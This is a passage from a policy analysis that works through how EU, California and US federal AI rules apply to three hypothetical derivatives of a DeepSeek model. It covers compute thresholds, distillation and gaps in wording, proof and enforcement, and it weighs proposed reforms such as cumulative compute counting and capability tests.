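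| Section 1532 | In force for defence work | Probably covered | Arguable | Probably escapes |
| Executive Order 14409 | In force, but voluntary | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The fine-tune uses 0.05% of the original compute. The EU's one-third threshold would be about 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP, 670 times what the fine-tune used. Under SB 53, the fine-tune is probably a frontier model. But the American company is not a frontier developer on the natural reading of the text published by Counsel Stack, because it has itself used only a thousandth of the required compute.

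Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* explains that the export rule also counted later training towards a model's total. The fine-tune would have needed a licence if the rule had not exempted models built on published weights with little additional training. Section 1532 has the opposite effect, because the less the American company changes, the harder it is to argue that anyone but DeepSeek developed the product.

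The fine-tune only "probably" escapes the EU rule, for two reasons. First, the one-third line is an indicator, so the European Commission could decide that removing a model's refusals had changed its systemic risk significantly. Second, the original developer might have kept its model out of Europe. Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines, if a developer has clearly excluded the EU market, a company that builds the model into a system and sells it there should count as the model's provider. The American company would then have a provider's duties even if it had not changed any of the model's weights.

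The further training is a much larger change. It uses 4 × 10^25 FLOP, or 20% of the original compute, and Pistillo and Villalobos's scaling law predicts a 2.7% fall in loss, enough for a general test to detect. Training a model from scratch with that much compute would use four times the amount at which the EU presumes high-impact capabilities. Because the company started from a larger model, the further training is still below the one-third line. It is also only 40% of SB 53's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. SB 1047 would have covered it, because it used more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP and, at Foley & Lardner's 2024 price, would have cost about $40 million, well above the bill's $10 million minimum.

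Under the export rule, the answer for this version depended on M, the compute needed to reproduce the best published model with the most efficient published methods. The rule allowed additional training without a licence up to a quarter of M or 2.5 × 10^25 operations, whichever was higher, so the company needed no licence if M was at least 1.6 × 10^26. If DeepSeek's model was the best available and DeepSeek had trained it efficiently, M would be about 2 × 10^26 and the limit 5 × 10^25. If DeepSeek had wasted half its compute, M would be 10^26 and the limit 2.5 × 10^25, and the company would have needed a licence. An exporter could not have determined from its own records how efficiently DeepSeek had trained its model, and so could not have calculated the limit.

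How section 1532 applies is less certain here than for the fine-tune. DeepSeek supplied five sixths of the total compute, which favours treating the model as DeepSeek's. But the American company contributed more compute than it took to train many well-known models, and the statute doesn't specify how much work makes a company the developer.

The student falls below every compute threshold except the EU's lowest, 10^23 FLOP. Its own training would reach that threshold with only a fiftieth of the total 5 × 10^24 FLOP, so the company is almost certainly a provider in the lower tier. The total is half of what the EU requires to presume that a model belongs in the upper tier. The student could still belong there if it matched the most advanced models, but somebody would have to show that it did. Pistillo and Villalobos think that SB 1047's category of derivatives could have included models made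 by reuse. That seems doubtful for this student, because the category covered only copies of the original model and the student contains none of the original's weights.

The result may change if the company instead builds the student from a trimmed version of the base model's weights, as Meta did with Llama 3.2 3B. The European Commission counts the compute used to train any existing weights that a developer builds into a model, which would put the student far above 10^25. But the student would then look like a modification of DeepSeek's model made with 2.5% of the original compute, so the company might not be its provider and could have fewer duties despite copying more of the original.

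Under Executive Order 14409, each derivative would count as a covered frontier model if it were good enough at hacking, regardless of these amounts. The threshold is classified. A model fine-tuned on security flaws might qualify even if the larger project did not. According to press reports, the framework exempts open models, so the company could avoid coverage by publishing its weights. It would have no legal duty to take part in either case.

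The export results depend more on the base model's publication than on any other fact. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* notes that the control covered only closed weights. If DeepSeek's model had been closed and subject to American jurisdiction, the rule would have restricted the fine-tune and the further-trained version. If the student had learned mainly from the model's private outputs, the rule would have attributed the teacher's 2 × 10^26 operations to the student.

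### Escape by wording, proof and enforcement

Most of the escapes in the table result from how the laws are worded. The American company could publish all its figures and still have no obligations under SB 53. Legislators can close such gaps by amending the text, though some are deliberate. The European Commission, for example, intended that most fine-tuning would not create a new provider.

A model can also escape a rule that covers it if nobody can prove that it is covered. For example, a supplier might rename a light fine-tune of a DeepSeek model and sell it to the Pentagon. Section 1532 would probably forbid this. Comparing the weights would very probably reveal the model's origin, but officials would first have to suspect something and obtain the weights. Compute rules have a similar weakness because regulators depend largely on developers' own figures.

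Distillation is the hardest case to prove. The owner of a closed model can look for accounts that request suspiciously large numbers of answers. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, reports that such direct attempts may be simple to stop, but buying conversations from third parties is harder to prevent. A developer that trains on purchased conversations may never have had an account with that model's owner. With an open-weight teacher, the student's developer can generate all the data on its own computers and leave no record with anyone else.

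Pistillo and Villalobos describe a related strategy in which a company trains an "incognito" teacher above the threshold, never releases it, and sells only a smaller student. This works less well under SB 53, because training a frontier model is enough to make a company a frontier developer. In the EU, a model can count as being on the market if a company uses it internally in a process that is essential for providing a product to others. The Commission might argue that producing the student was such a process, but it would first have to discover that the teacher existed.

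Enforcement fails when officials do not act even though a rule covers a model and proof is available. For 18 months, nobody had to obtain a licence under the export rule while it was legally in effect. Full enforcement is also impractical because there are so many derivatives. By the end of 2024, the website Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 fine-tuned or otherwise modified versions of Meta's Llama models, according to Pistillo and Villalobos. Most were probably harmless, but regulators could not examine them all.

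The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that, under the law itself, providers of models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Laws against harmful conduct can cover some of what these rules miss. Executive Order 14409 also directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. A hacker commits the same crime whichever model he uses, so changing the model's weights does not put him outside the law. But prosecution usually comes after the damage, and it cannot deter attackers beyond the reach of American police.

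### Counting compute cumulatively

One fix is to count all the compute that contributed to a model's weights, whoever used it. Pistillo and Villalobos raised this idea because the 2023 executive order did not specify whether fine-tuning counted. The EU and California rules count fine-tuning, but they may leave nobody responsible for the total. Legislators could instead give the duties to whichever company releases the latest version.

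That would cover the further-trained model in the example, but it would also cover the fine-tune and thousands of hobby projects based on large open models. Pistillo and Villalobos reject it for this reason. Fine-tuning usually takes less than 1% of the compute used in the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%, so regulators could not track every case. Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning only once it exceeds 15% of the original compute, in one project or in total.

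This is a better rule for general capability than the EU's one-third line. Under the scaling law they use, adding a third of the original compute lowers loss by 4.2%, roughly twice the smallest change they consider detectable. Their 15% line would cover the further-trained model but not the fine-tune. It would also limit the effect of dividing work among several companies, provided each company passed on its compute figures and the next had to add them up.

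They argue that the burden would fall on large organisations, because 15% of a 10^26 FLOP training run cost more than $15 million when they wrote. As compute gets cheaper, the burden would reach smaller organisations. Cumulative counting doesn't catch a small fine-tune that removes a model's refusals, nor does it catch a student model trained from fresh weights unless the law also counts the teacher's compute.

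### Adding a distillation clause

Pistillo and Villalobos propose two ways to cover students. A law could apply to every student whose teacher was above the threshold, however little compute the student used. This would cover the student in the example, but also a toy model that had learned almost nothing. Alternatively, the law could lower its threshold tenfold for students, to 10^25 FLOP in the United States and 10^24 in the EU. The student in the example, at 5 × 10^24 FLOP, would then be in the EU's upper tier but still outside an American rule.

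Lowering the threshold tenfold is simple, but it depends on their least certain estimate. If distillation typically cuts the compute needed by a factor of only 2.5, the lower threshold would class many weak student models as dangerous. If methods have improved since 2024, even a tenfold reduction might be too small.

New York's deleted clause avoided this by also requiring the student to have similar capabilities. But it applied only if the distillation cost more than $5 million. At $100 million for 10^26 FLOP, the student in the example would have cost exactly $5 million, so the clause would not have covered it. Any later fall in prices would have put it further below the threshold. A minimum set in FLOP would not depend on prices. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn report that a similar Arizona bill, HB 4098, copied New York's criteria for compute, cost and distillation.

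Any such clause also has to specify how much a model must learn from a teacher before it counts as a student. Developers often combine outputs from several models, and ordinary web pages now contain much AI-written text. A company that trains on these pages may not know which models wrote that text. Learning from a powerful teacher is therefore a good reason to test a student, but not a strong one for automatically treating it as equally dangerous.

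### A compute filter followed by capability tests

*LawAI's comments on the Draft Report* (Arnold and Bernardo, 2025), which responds to a draft of the California report on frontier AI, recommends using compute as a first filter and capability tests as a complement. Compute is easy to measure in advance, but capability tests correspond more closely to risk. With both, a large but harmless model need not face all the requirements that apply to a dangerous one.

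If only models above 10^26 FLOP take the test, it can only remove models from the rule's coverage, so the student in the example would escape without being examined. Lowering the filter to 10^24 FLOP would mean the student is tested. Pistillo and Villalobos counted fewer than 40 organisations with a model above that level at the end of 2024, though there must be many more now. A law could instead keep the higher filter and add a second route to testing for students of powerful models and for modifications that remove safeguards.

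Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn object that a multi-part qualitative test would create too much uncertainty and discourage innovation. This objection is serious if every small company has to judge for itself whether its product is dangerous, but much weaker if a clear trigger determines who must submit a model and a public agency runs a specified test. The test would also need to allow plenty of inference compute.

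Arnold and Bernardo suggest treating derivatives differently depending on the duty. One set of documents can cover several similar models if separate sets would only duplicate paperwork, but a rule that aims to prevent a particular harm may have to apply to derivatives and distilled models as well. This approach would suit the 0.05% fine-tune, whose maker would not have to describe the base model's training again but would have to keep, for example, a safeguard against helping with biological weapons.

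They also want someone competent to update the definitions regularly, within limits set by a clause that explains the law's purpose. California has taken a first step with SB 53, which requires the state's Department of Technology to assess the definition of a frontier model by 1 January 2027, according to Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn. The department could use that review to consider student models and jointly trained models, although the duty to assess the definition doesn't by itself allow the department to change it.

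### Duties on the developer instead of the model

Another approach is to regulate companies that build frontier models and apply the duties to everything they release. SB 53 does this in part. A large laboratory could not avoid the duties by distilling its main model into a cheaper product, and nobody would have to decide whether the product was a "new" model. The approach would work well for undisclosed teacher models and for a company's own derivatives.

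It would miss all three derivatives in the example, because the American company has never trained a frontier model. For now, Arnold and Bernardo prefer compute thresholds, combined with other measures, to thresholds based on the developer. They consider compute the clearest measurable indicator of risk. A small company can also make a dangerous derivative, particularly when it starts from published weights.

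Legislators can reduce that gap by requiring the original developer, before it publishes the weights, to test the worst version of the model that others could cheaply make. A developer could not reasonably be held responsible for what another company adds with 4 × 10^25 FLOP, so for a project of that size it is better to regulate the company doing the work.

Cloud companies could help identify such projects. Under the 2025 export rule, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a cloud provider that helped certain foreign-owned customers train a controlled model was supposed to ask whether they planned to export it. The rule is no longer in effect, but a domestic law could require similar questions about large training runs.

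This would detect some derivatives more easily than others. One example in the European Commission's guidelines equates 370,000 hours on an H100, a widely used AI chip, with 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. At that rate, the further training would occupy 10,000 chips for about 95 days, which a cloud provider could hardly overlook. The student would need 1,000 chips for about four months. The fine-tune would need only 100 chips for 24 days, and the provider would have little reason to single it out from other customers' work.
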